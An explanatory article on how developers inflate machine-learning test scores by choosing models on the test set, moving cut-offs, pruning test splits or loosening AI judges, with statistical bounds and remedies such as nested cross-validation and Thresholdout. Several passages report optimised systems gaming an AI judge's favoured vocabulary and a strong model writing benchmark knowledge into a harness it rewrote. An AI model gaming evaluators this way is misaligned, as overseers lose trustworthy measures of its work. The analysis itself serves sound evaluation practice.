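# Gaming the evaluator, the threshold and the test split in repeated model development

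## What does it mean to game an evaluator, a threshold or a split?

Developers of machine-learning models test a model on cases whose right answers they know, count how often it succeeds, and use that score to decide what to do next. Gaming means that the score rises but the model's quality does not. The model itself need not be the cause. The *evaluator* is everything that turns a model's outputs into a score: the metric, the scoring code, and any human or AI judge with its instructions. A *threshold* is a cutoff applied to either a model's output scores or the final result. The *split* is the assignment of data items to training, validation and test sets. A developer who changes any of these after seeing results, or who picks among many models by their results, can end up with a score that is calculated correctly but misrepresents the model.

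### The development loop

Most model development follows the same few steps:

1. Train a version of the model.
2. Score it on data outside the training set.
3. Keep the version if it beats the best score so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Change something (the data, the settings, the prompt) and go back to step 1.
5. When time or money runs out, report the best version and its score.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this the train-test paradigm and describe it as a variant of trial and error. Developers can do anything in training, so long as the result looks good in testing. Hardt and Recht add that trial and error is sound only if the testing protocol can withstand the pressure developers put on it. One measure of that pressure is the *search budget*, the number of versions developers try, or scores they request, before making the final choice.

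The practice predates the term "machine learning benchmark". Around 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs trained a character recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first train-test split. After some tuning, Bledsoe got an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow at the Burroughs Corporation then got 41.7% on the same split. A group at the Stanford Research Institute that included Richard Duda and Peter Hart later reached 31.7% on the same characters. In their 1973 textbook, Duda and Hart warned about repeatedly refining a classifier, guided each time by another test on the same data. They called this "training on the testing data" and said it often goes unnoticed until new samples arrive.

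### What a test score estimates

The usual protection is to divide the data by role. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes three roles. Developers use training data to fit the model's parameters. They use the *validation set* to choose between versions, such as which architecture to use, when to stop training and where to put a threshold. They use the *test set*, or *holdout*, only to estimate performance on new cases. If a developer watches a data set to decide when to stop training, that set is development data, whatever the file is called.

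Suppose that the model is final before anyone looks at the test set. Its score is then an unbiased estimate of the share of new cases, from the same population, that it would get right. "Unbiased" means that the errors would average out over many test sets. Any single test set will still miss by some amount, and the standard error gives the typical size of the miss. For a model that is right on a proportion p of cases, and a test set of n independent cases,

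SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so about 19 test sets in 20 would give a score within 1.9 points of the true value. Halving the error takes four times the data. Small test sets are close to useless for fine comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents, describes holdouts of four to eight cases, in which a single case moves the score by 12 to 25 points.

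The formula holds only for independent cases, but test items often come in clusters. Baygin and colleagues approximate the effective number of cases as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the average number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, with ρ = 0.6, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments. Similarly, if 1,000 test prompts are 200 prompts in five wordings each, and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 333 and the standard error at 90% accuracy grows from 0.95 to 1.6 percentage points.

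It also requires a model developed without using the test set. The standard error measures the chance variation in a single draw, so it doesn't account for someone making many draws and keeping the best.

### A filter for harmful requests

Suppose a team is building a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. The team has 10,000 prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It puts 8,000 in the training set, 1,000 in the validation set and 1,000 in the test set. Half the test prompts are harmful.

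For each prompt, the filter produces a score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence reason. If the score is above 0.5, the filter blocks the prompt. This 0.5 is the *cut-off*, the score above which a case counts as positive. An AI judge, a language model with written instructions, compares the decision and the reason with the human label and marks the case right or wrong. The company will release the filter if it gets at least 90% of the test cases right. This 90% is the *pass bar*, the level a result must reach to count as a success or permit a release. People use "threshold" for both the cut-off and the pass bar, which causes much confusion.

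The current version gets 880 test prompts right, or 88%. There are at least four ways to reach 90% without building a better filter.

**Choosing models by test score.** The team trains twenty more versions, scores them all on the test prompts and keeps the top one, which gets 902 right. Each score is the version's true quality plus luck, which typically moves the score about a point either way. The top score of twenty probably includes good luck and so overstates that version's true quality. The overstatement that comes from choosing a version by its score is *selection bias*, and it grows as the team tries more versions. If the team also uses earlier test scores to shape later versions, the result is *adaptive overfitting*.

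**Moving the threshold.** The team notices that the filter scored a cluster of harmful test prompts between 0.45 and 0.5, just under the cut-off, and lowers the cut-off to 0.45. The filter now catches 25 more harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 4 more harmless ones, which brings its total of correct decisions to 901. The underlying model hasn't changed, but the team has fitted the cut-off to these particular prompts. Alternatively, the team could leave the filter alone and persuade the company that 88% was always good enough. The score would still be a fair estimate, but the filter would have passed by a lower standard.

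To game the split, the team goes through the 120 failures and moves 30 prompts that look ambiguous out of the test set. The filter is now right on 880 of the remaining 970, or 90.7%. Some of those 30 prompts may well be ambiguous, but nobody searched as hard for ambiguous prompts among the 880 successes. The team could also raise the score by reshuffling the 10,000 prompts and retraining until it gets an easy test set.

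**Changing the evaluator.** The team rewrites the judge's instructions so that a roughly correct reason counts as correct, and runs the judge again on the stored outputs. Twenty-five cases change from wrong to right, which brings the number marked correct to 905. The team can get the same effect without changing the instructions, by teaching the filter to use wording that the judge tends to pass. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that this happened in a production system when a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the AI judge favored. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision with which the system identified actual defects did not change.

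None of these steps is wrong in itself. Labels can be ambiguous, judges have bugs, and the cut-off has to sit somewhere. If the team had picked 0.45 on the validation set before running the test, that choice would have been fine. The problem is *outcome access*, which means that someone who can still change the model or the evaluation knows anything about the test results, even a single score or a yes-or-no answer. The alternative is to *freeze* the evaluator, the threshold and the split, that is, to fix them before outcome access in a form that others can check.

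### Gaming without intent

The word "gaming" suggests cheating, and some developers do cheat. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists incentives to game among the familiar complaints about benchmarks. But the team in the example could take every step in good faith, and the number would be just as wrong. Baygin and colleagues point out that, in validation generally, using one test set to guide repeated decisions is enough to produce optimistic results, even without misconduct or a defective model.

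The same holds for an automatic search. An optimiser needs no representation of the judge's weakness, as Wahi observes, because a rule that keeps high-scoring outputs will by itself concentrate on those the judge overrates. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning a model's settings on test data is common, and the overfitting that follows may be unintentional. A reader who trusts the team's honesty still has no reason to trust its 90.2%, because intent matters for assigning blame but doesn't help anyone work out how far the number is off.

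### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply, and each country tended to pick the measure whose past relation to national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had picked. In July of that year Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies Goodhart's paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart never meant it as a theory, and in a recollection that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) calls it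 a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The banks had in effect run the development loop by comparing several candidates on past data and keeping the best performer. They then acted on it. Selecting a measure this way and acting on it are different ways to ruin it, but the short form of the law does not distinguish between them.

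*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a metric, M, can break its relation to the goal, G, that it stands in for. These mechanisms do not correspond one to one with the four routes in the example, but they are close enough to be useful.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the case M = G + noise. Selecting for a high M selects for both high G and high noise, so G will predictably be lower than M among the winners. This happens when the team chooses models by test score, or when it tries many cut-offs or random splits and keeps the best. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

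How much harm it does depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. The effect is strong when the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, so that among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. The noise in a score from 1,000 independent prompts is close to normal, so the team's top scorer is probably still a reasonable version to pick, and the mistake is reporting its score without accounting for the selection. A judge that is occasionally wrong by a huge margin is more dangerous to optimise against, because the version picked may itself be bad.

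*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Suppose the team checked the AI judge against human markers on ordinary one-sentence reasons and found good agreement. After two hundred rounds of optimisation, the filter produces reasons of a kind that no human marker ever saw, so the earlier check is no evidence about them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply. Extremal Goodhart fits the evaluator route when developers exploit a judge without changing its instructions.

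In *causal* Goodhart, the person who relies on the metric breaks the relation by intervening. The simplest subtype is metric manipulation. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades, which changes M without changing G. Loosening the judge's instructions and removing failed prompts from the test set are also metric manipulation, as is lowering the pass bar if M is the verdict "pass". A subtler form of causal Goodhart doesn't require tampering with the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. An evaluator that has learned to reward length will then lead to longer answers that are no better.

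*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. If the company sets the pass bar and pays the team a bonus for clearing it, the team has a reason to raise the score by whichever of the four routes takes the least effort. Manheim and Garrabrant call the incentive version a cobra effect, after the supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed the snakes. The second party can also be an AI agent that runs the loop for the team.

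### Selection and contamination

A test score can also be too high because test items, or close copies of them, have leaked into the model's training data. Developers call this *contamination*. Baygin and colleagues, like many writers, use "leakage" for both contamination and repeated use of a test set. The two work differently, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

In contamination, information flows from the test items into the model's parameters. Suppose that 100 of the team's 1,000 test prompts were also in the training data, and that the filter gets all of those right and 88% of the other 900. Its score is 892 out of 1,000, or 89.2%, which is too high from the first run, whatever the search budget. In selection, information flows from the scores to whoever chooses the next version or the final one, and no test item enters training. The first version's first score is sound,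 and bias enters when someone uses the scores to choose a version.

Information from the test set can leak into training even when no whole test item does. Baygin and colleagues describe a developer who uses all the data, including the test labels, to choose input features that look predictive, and only then sets test data aside. With 10,000 meaningless features and 60 random labels, some features will look predictive by chance. In their constructed demonstration, accuracy was 93.3% when feature selection used all the data and 51.7%, close to random guessing, when it used only the training portion.

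The usual warning sign for selection is that the chosen version does better on the data that guided the choice than on other data. Contamination can leave no such gap. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports an example from ALFWorld, a well-known benchmark of text-based household tasks. A strong language model repeatedly rewrote the harness, the program code around the model under test, and the researchers kept several task types out of the data that guided this search. The finished harnesses still achieved nearly perfect scores on the test set. According to the paper, the strong model probably knew the benchmark already and wrote that knowledge into the code. This raised the search, validation and test scores together, which made the harnesses look able to handle new tasks.

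A team that suspects selection can draw fresh prompts from the same source and score its chosen filter on them once. If it suspects contamination, prompts from the same source may not help, because the model may have seen them too.

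## Why does choosing models by their test score inflate that score?

The version with the best test score probably leads partly because of luck. The size of the resulting selection bias depends mostly on how many versions were compared and whether earlier scores influenced later versions.

### The best of k scores

Go back to an earlier stage of the harmful-request filter, when its true accuracy was 80% and the standard error on 1,000 independent test prompts was about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose the team finished k versions before seeing any test score, and all k are equally good. Version i then scores

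Sᵢ = 0.80 + σzᵢ,

where σ is the standard error and zᵢ is close to a standard normal variable. The team reports the highest score. If the errors are independent, the largest zᵢ falls below a value x only when all k of them do, which has probability Φ(x)ᵏ, where Φ is the normal distribution function. The average of this largest value is 1.54 for k = 10 and 2.51 for k = 100. Multiplied by σ, that makes the best of 10 equal versions look about 1.9 points too good, and the best of 100 about 3.2.

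The excess grows slowly with k, for a reason that takes only a few lines to prove. Let M be the largest of the k errors. For any λ > 0,

exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ k·exp(λ²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of k positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing λ = √(2 ln k)/σ gives

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln k).

For 100 versions, the bound is 3.8 points, a little above the exact value of 3.2. Increasing the number of versions to 10,000 makes the bound only 1.4 times as large.

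Although the inflation grows slowly, it can still decide whether a model is released. The team in the first example had a filter that scored 88%, tried twenty more versions and found one that got 902 prompts right. If all twenty had a true accuracy of 88% and independent errors, the best of them would get about 899 right on average. The chance that at least one reached the 90% pass bar would be roughly 40%, against about 3% for a single version. So a score of 90.2% is weak evidence that the team improved the filter.

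That calculation overstates the problem in one respect, since versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this in a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. When they re-split the private test data at random, the scores of the top 50 submissions mostly moved up or down together. Suppose that every pair of versions has errors with correlation ρ. Then

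zᵢ = √ρ·c + √(1 − ρ)·uᵢ,

where c is luck that all versions share and uᵢ is luck specific to version i. The shared part moves every score equally and can't affect who wins, so the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Two versions that are both right 80% of the time, and of which exactly one is right on 80 of the 1,000 prompts, have ρ = 0.75. That halves the excess, to about 1.6 points for the best of 100. The shared luck remains in the reported number, but it is ordinary sampling error and averages out to zero.

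The versions usually also differ in true accuracy, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true accuracies are normally distributed and the errors are independent, that part is τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the lead, where τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and σ that of the errors. If τ equals σ, the best of 100 versions scores about 4.5 points above the average version, and half of that lead will persist on new prompts. If τ is twice σ, four fifths of the lead will persist.

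### A margin that covers every version

Instead of estimating the average excess, a team can ask for a margin of error wide enough to cover all k versions at once. Hoeffding's inequality says that, for one model fixed in advance, the chance of a test score missing the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The union bound says that the chance of at least one of k events is at most the sum of their chances. Together they limit the chance of any version missing by more than ε to 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

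ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

The bound doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed or independent across versions, so it is safe but loose, as the figures for 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05 show.

| Versions fixed in advance | Average excess of the best, in points | Margin that covers all versions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 7.3 |

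The middle column assumes a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors.

In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) rearrange the same formula to calculate how large the test set must be, a question they often hear from developers. For a margin of 2 points with 95% confidence, one model needs 4,612 cases. A hundred models fixed in advance need 10,368, so testing a hundred times as many models takes little more than twice the data.

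No estimation method can fully remove the dependence on k. Blum and Hardt prove that, in the worst case, any method of tracking the best score so far has an error of order √(log k / n), even if all k classifiers are fixed in advance. But √(log k) grows slowly enough that most projects can tolerate it.

Hubis and colleagues point out that the formula gives no guarantee once a later version depends on an earlier version's test score, because the versions are then no longer fixed in advance. Drawing a new test set for each version would restore the guarantee, but 100 versions would need more than a million cases.

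### Voting on coin flips

How badly can the guarantee fail? A well-known construction reaches a high score without learning anything about the task. Suppose that a developer has no idea which prompts are harmful. The developer submits k random rules, each of which in effect tosses a coin for every prompt, and receives the k test scores. Every rule has a true accuracy of 50%. The developer then does the following:

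1. Reverse every rule that scored below 50%, so that one with 48% becomes one with 52%.
2. For each prompt, output the answer that most of the rules now give.

On 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a coin-flip score is 1.58 percentage points. The best of 100 rules scores about 54%, and the best of 1,000 scores about 55%, roughly as the previous calculation predicts.

A majority vote of the rules does far better on the test prompts. After the reversals, the rules score 51.26% on average. With 100 rules, the number of correct votes on a test prompt has a mean of 51.26 and a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is right with probability Φ(1.26/5), or 60%. With 1,000 rules, the mean is 512.6 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so the majority is right 79% of the time. On new prompts, the vote's expected accuracy is still 50%.

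The calculation assumes that the votes on a prompt remain independent once the scores are known, which Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Each rule is then right on any particular prompt with a probability equal to its score. In general, the vote scores about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), or roughly 50% plus √(k/n)/π when k is much smaller than n.

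Blum and Hardt use a slightly weaker version, which discards rules that score below 50% instead of reversing them. With 1,000 prompts, it would score about 57% and 71% for the two search budgets. They simulated it with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the score. The reported score climbed well above chance as the number of submissions grew, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this, because their theorem still holds when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, or about 3 points for 1,000 prompts.

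A stronger version gives more weight to rules whose scores are further from 50%. The vote then reaches about 62% with 100 queries and 84% with 1,000. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with random queries, no method that decides each case separately can beat this weighting.

Combining coin flips inflates the test score by accumulating many small pieces of luck, and ordinary development can do the same. Suppose the team makes 20 changes to the 80% filter one after another. Each change affects 10 test prompts that the others leave alone, and is as likely to break a correct decision as to repair a wrong one. None of the changes helps on new prompts. If the team picked the single best of the 20, it would gain about 0.6 points on the test set. If it kept every change that raised the score and reverted the rest, it would gain about 2.5 points. The second procedure is the development loop, and it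 makes no more scoring requests than the first.

### Why the logarithm disappears

The union bound has to cover every model the developer could have ended up with. For 100 versions fixed in advance, that means 100 models. In the vote, the developer may or may not reverse each of the k rules, so the test scores determine which of 2ᵏ possible classifiers is the final one. With 2ᵏ in place of k, the logarithm in the formula becomes roughly k ln 2, and the margin grows like √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

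With 1,000 prompts and 100 queries, the margin widens from 6.4 points to 19. The plain vote's 10-point excess fits inside the wider margin but not the narrower one. With 1,000 queries, the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful for an accuracy between 0 and 100%.

In the vote, the developer uses only whether each score was above or below 50%. A developer who responds differently to every possible score has n + 1 branches at each step, and up to (n + 1)ᵏ possible outcomes after k steps. Feldman and colleagues use this count to prove that, for two classes, the inflation is at most of order √(k log n / n). The vote achieves order √(k/n), so the worst case is known up to a factor of order √(log n).

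One thousand balanced yes-or-no labels hold up to 1,000 bits of information, and every score reveals some of it. A developer who can choose the answer submitted for each prompt can learn the labels without voting. After scoring one full list of answers, the developer changes a single answer and sees whether the score rises or falls, which reveals that prompt's label. The developer repeats this for the other prompts and, after 1,000 submissions, knows every label and can score 100%.

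The worst case is milder when there are many classes, because a random guess is then rarely right. Feldman and colleagues show that with m classes, reaching the same bias takes at least on the order of m times as many queries, as long as k stays below roughly n/m. They also tried their attack on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. Their most effective version, which used an existing model to narrow each image down to two likely labels, overfitted by about 3% after 5,000 queries.

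These results show the most that adaptivity can inflate a score, and a developer who isn't attacking the test set may inflate it far less. But someone who knows only that there were 100 rounds of feedback can't use the narrower 6.4-point margin, because it depends on how the team behaved, which can't be inferred from the final score.

### Limits on every scoring method

The vote exploits a test set that returns exact scores. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that even a method that adds noise or sometimes withholds a score can stay accurate for only a limited number of questions from a developer.

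A *statistical query* is a question about what share of a population has some property, such as the share of cases a model gets right. A method that holds n cases from the population must give answers close to the truth about the population, which may differ from the truth about the n cases. If the queries are fixed in advance, the plain average over the n cases is accurate for a number of queries nearly exponential in n, but if each query may depend on earlier answers, no computationally efficient method stays accurate for all sequences of about n³ queries.

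The proof constructs a questioner who knows the population but not which n cases the method holds. In each round, the questioner asks about n² questions built from a *fingerprinting code*, which was designed to trace pirated copies of films or software by their watermarks. As long as the answers are accurate, they reveal one of the hidden cases. The questioner then leaves that case out and starts another round. After nearly n rounds, the questioner knows almost all the cases and can easily find a question on which the method must fail.

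Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, cut the number of questions to about n² by replacing the repeated rounds with an interactive code that exposes the hidden cases within a single sequence. There is little room to lower that number further, because an efficient method could already answer nearly n² adaptive questions.

Both theorems assume that one-way functions exist, because the questioner has to encrypt part of each question. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. The theorems also require each case to have enough features that the n cases can't cover every possible combination. With unlimited computing power, a method can sometimes answer exponentially many adaptive questions, but not if the number of features is very large. Steinke and Ullman show that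 about n² binary features are enough to rule out every method, efficient or not.

A better scoring method can raise the limit a lot but can't remove it. For n = 1,000 test cases, n² is a million, but the theorems give only orders of magnitude, not usable cut-offs. They also concern a questioner who is trying to defeat the method, so they don't predict that an ordinary team will cause this much damage.

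### When the search picks a worse model

When all versions of a model are equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest test score does no harm beyond inflating the reported score. If the versions differ in quality, noise in the score can also lead to choosing a worse model. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, separated these two effects in experiments with small data sets.

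They first generated 1,000 data sets of 64 cases each from a known distribution, so that they could compute each model's true error. On each data set they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, to reduce its four-fold cross-validation error. This is the average error from training on three quarters of the data and testing on the remaining quarter, with each quarter used once for testing. The cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance patterns in the sample.

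Cawley and Talbot attribute this inflation to the variance of the score. A constant bias, which developers usually try to avoid, doesn't affect the choice between models because it shifts every candidate's score equally. Noise does affect the choice, because the best-scoring setting varies from sample to sample and can be far from the truly best one. When they enlarged the validation set from 64 to 256 cases, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the true optimum.

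Choosing a model by its score is more likely to go wrong when there are more settings to tune. One study compared a classifier that has one scale setting for all input features with a variant that has a separate setting for each feature. The variant includes the simpler classifier as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. But across thirteen benchmark data sets, the simpler classifier was significantly better on most and the variant on only one. On heart-disease data with 170 training cases and 13 features, the variant had the better selection score, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler classifier.

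Tuning a model on all the data and then cross-validating with those settings fixed can make its error rate look too low, because the held-out data has already influenced the settings. The sound procedure repeats the tuning in each fold, using only that fold's training data. In a comparison of the two procedures on thirteen data sets, with only two hyperparameters to tune, tuning on all the data gave a lower error rate on all thirteen, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on eleven. The bias ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. It was largest on breast-cancer data, where three competing classifiers differed by only 0.22 points under the sound procedure.

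Applying the same biased procedure to every method does not make a comparison fair, because the bias is larger for methods whose selection score is noisier. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut that tunes on the first five splits of a data set and uses the median settings for all the others. The shortcut favoured one classifier over another by a statistically significant amount on five of the thirteen data sets, and it hid the poor performance of the least reliable tuning methods.

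### How often tuning goes too far

Those data sets were mostly small, and the classifiers are now old. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, asked how common the problem is in more recent work. They distinguish two quantities. *Meta-overfitting* is the gap between the chosen configuration's true error and its validation error, so it measures how misleading the number is. *Overtuning* measures how much worse the choice itself became. If c₁, …, c_t are the configurations that led on validation error up to step t, then

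overtuning at t = error(c_t) − the lowest of error(c₁), …, error(c_t),

where "error" means true error, which they estimate on a separate test set. Dividing by the largest improvement over the first configuration gives *relative* overtuning. Suppose a search starts at 20% error, passes through a leader with 16% and ends on one with 17%. It has overtuned by 1 point out of a possible gain of 4, or 0.25. A search that ended at 21% would have a relative overtuning of 1.25, and the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

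Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large public collections of tuning runs, all based on random search or fixed grids. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. About 10% had relative overtuning above 1, which the researchers call severe. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% did so severely.

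These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test result by more than 0.001, because the ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. The 10% is therefore a share of the remaining runs, not the chance that an arbitrary tuning run will do harm.

To find out what makes overtuning more likely, they analysed 14,400 runs from one collection, each of which tried 500 random configurations. The runs covered every combination of four learning algorithms, three metrics, three data sizes and four ways of computing the validation score, on ten data sets with ten repetitions each. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single validation split. Having 5,000 cases instead of 500 cut them by 47%. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible tree-based method, as for a simple linear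 model. In their fitted model, the odds roughly doubled over the first 250 configurations and hardly changed over the next 250.

Some of the runs in that collection used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration, the kind of feedback that makes the worst case so bad. Overtuning was slightly more likely in these runs than with random search, but smaller when it occurred. One of the two optimisers also found configurations that were measurably better on the test data. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the optimiser's internal model of the scores may smooth out some of the noise.

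A change to the validation procedure can make the score more misleading while improving the choice of model. In the runs that used a single validation split and the ranking metric ROC AUC, drawing a new split for each configuration widened the gap between validation and test scores by about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation formula predicts an increase, because scores from different splits have less random error in common. Yet the chosen configurations came about 0.006 closer to the best one tried.

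## Can one test set answer many questions safely?

One test set can support many decisions if developers learn little about it from each answer. Otherwise, they need a new test set for each answer. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees, but most of these require far more data than a typical team has.

### A single use, or fresh data each time

The simplest protection is to score the model on the holdout only once. *Predicting recovery following stroke* calls such a holdout a lock box. The researchers divided their data into five groups, balanced for factors such as initial severity. They did all training and tuning on four groups, and used the fifth only to score the model after finalizing it.

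Because the score can't influence the model, Hoeffding's inequality applies with k = 1, and a margin of 1 point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 items. But the team can use the lock box for only one question. If they improve the filter after seeing its score, the prompts in the lock box become validation data.

A team that needs more answers can draw a fresh test set each time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this procedure for AI agents that propose updates to themselves. Each update is final before anyone collects its test sample, and all the updates share one allowance for error. Suppose the filter team plans 100 versions and accepts a 5% chance that any of the scores is off by more than a point. Each version is then allowed a 0.05% chance of error, which takes 41,500 items per version and about 4.1 million in all. If the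 team had fixed all 100 versions before seeing any score, one set of 41,500 items would have been enough.

Exhausted test sets can still serve as development data. Hubis and colleagues built a system that releases each one to the developers for this purpose. They assume that the team can keep sampling from an unchanging population, but acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, for example in medicine.

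Trying ideas side by side takes far less test data than trying them one after another, because the amount needed depends mostly on how often the team responds to scores, not on how many versions it tests. If the team tests its 100 versions in two batches of 50 and uses the first batch's scores to design the second, it needs only two test sets, with 83,000 items in total. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) also finds that the best protection depends on the number of rounds of feedback. Splitting the data works well for a few rounds, while adding noise to every answer works better for many.

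### Nested cross-validation

Some teams have too little data to lock any of it away. They can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each fold, as in the sound procedure that Cawley and Talbot compared with tuning on all the data:

1. Divide the data into several outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run the whole development procedure on the rest, including an inner cross-validation that chooses features, settings and the cut-off.
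3. Train the chosen configuration on all of that data, and score it once on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the scores.

Each outer fold in nested cross-validation is in effect a small lock box. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested the method on simulated data sets of 40 samples, each with 6,000 features unrelated to the label. When they tuned a classifier by ordinary cross-validation, the estimated error was below 30% on 38% of the data sets, although the classifiers did no better than chance on new data. Nested cross-validation gave estimates very close to the error on independent data. A larger sample reduces the bias of ordinary cross-validation but doesn't remove it. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, ordinary cross-validation still gave better-than-chance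 accuracy on 1,000 samples of pure noise, while nested cross-validation and a separate test set almost always gave results consistent with 50%.

Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computing time. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the inner search trains one model for every combination of outer fold, inner fold and configuration. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 100 configurations, that is 2,500 models, which is feasible for a small classifier but impractical for a model that takes a week to train.

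The average also describes a procedure, not a particular model. Different outer folds may lead to different settings, and the final model the team trains on all the data has no test score.

Baygin and colleagues note that nested cross-validation can't repair an unrepresentative sample, wrong labels, or an outer split that puts related items on both sides. It also can't stop a team that dislikes the nested score from changing the procedure and running everything again, which turns the outer folds into validation data. *Machine learning for medical imaging* calls this "overfitting by observer" and considers it harder to detect than ordinary leakage. Published studies often have no private test set that would reveal it.

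### Thresholdout

In Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the holdout sits behind a program called Thresholdout. Developers can do whatever they like with the training set, but they can query the holdout only through the program. Whoever runs it chooses a tolerance T, a noise level σ and a budget B. For accuracy scores, it works as follows:

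1. Add random noise to T to get a working tolerance.
2. When a developer submits a version, stop if the budget is used up.
3. Compute the version's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout, and add fresh noise to the working tolerance.
4. If the two accuracies differ by no more than this noisy tolerance, return the training accuracy.
5. Otherwise, return the holdout accuracy plus noise, subtract 1 from the budget, and draw new noise for the working tolerance.

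Suppose the tolerance is 4 points. A version of the filter that scores 90% on the training set and 88% on the holdout will probably get the answer 90% and use none of the budget. A version that scores 97% and 88% will probably get an answer near 88%, such as 88.3%, and use one unit.

In step 4, the developer learns only that the holdout accuracy is close to the training accuracy, which they already know. Step 5 reveals more, so each use of it counts against a limit. The noise stops a developer from working out the labels of individual items by submitting versions right at the edge of the tolerance. It gives the program *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one holdout item barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. A developer who sees only such answers can't do much to fit a model to those particular items.

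The guarantee covers m queries, however the developer chooses them. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the holdout size is at least of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{ B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }.

The total number of queries can be exponential in the holdout size n, because it appears only inside logarithms. The budget B is the tighter constraint, because it has to grow more slowly than n².

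Dwork and colleagues tried the program on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. A simulated analyst then did something quite ordinary:

1. Measure how strongly each feature correlates with the label on each set.
2. Keep the features whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation.
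3. Take the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on each label.

With a standard holdout, this classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. Comparing the two scores would not have revealed the overfitting, because the analyst had used both sets to choose the features.

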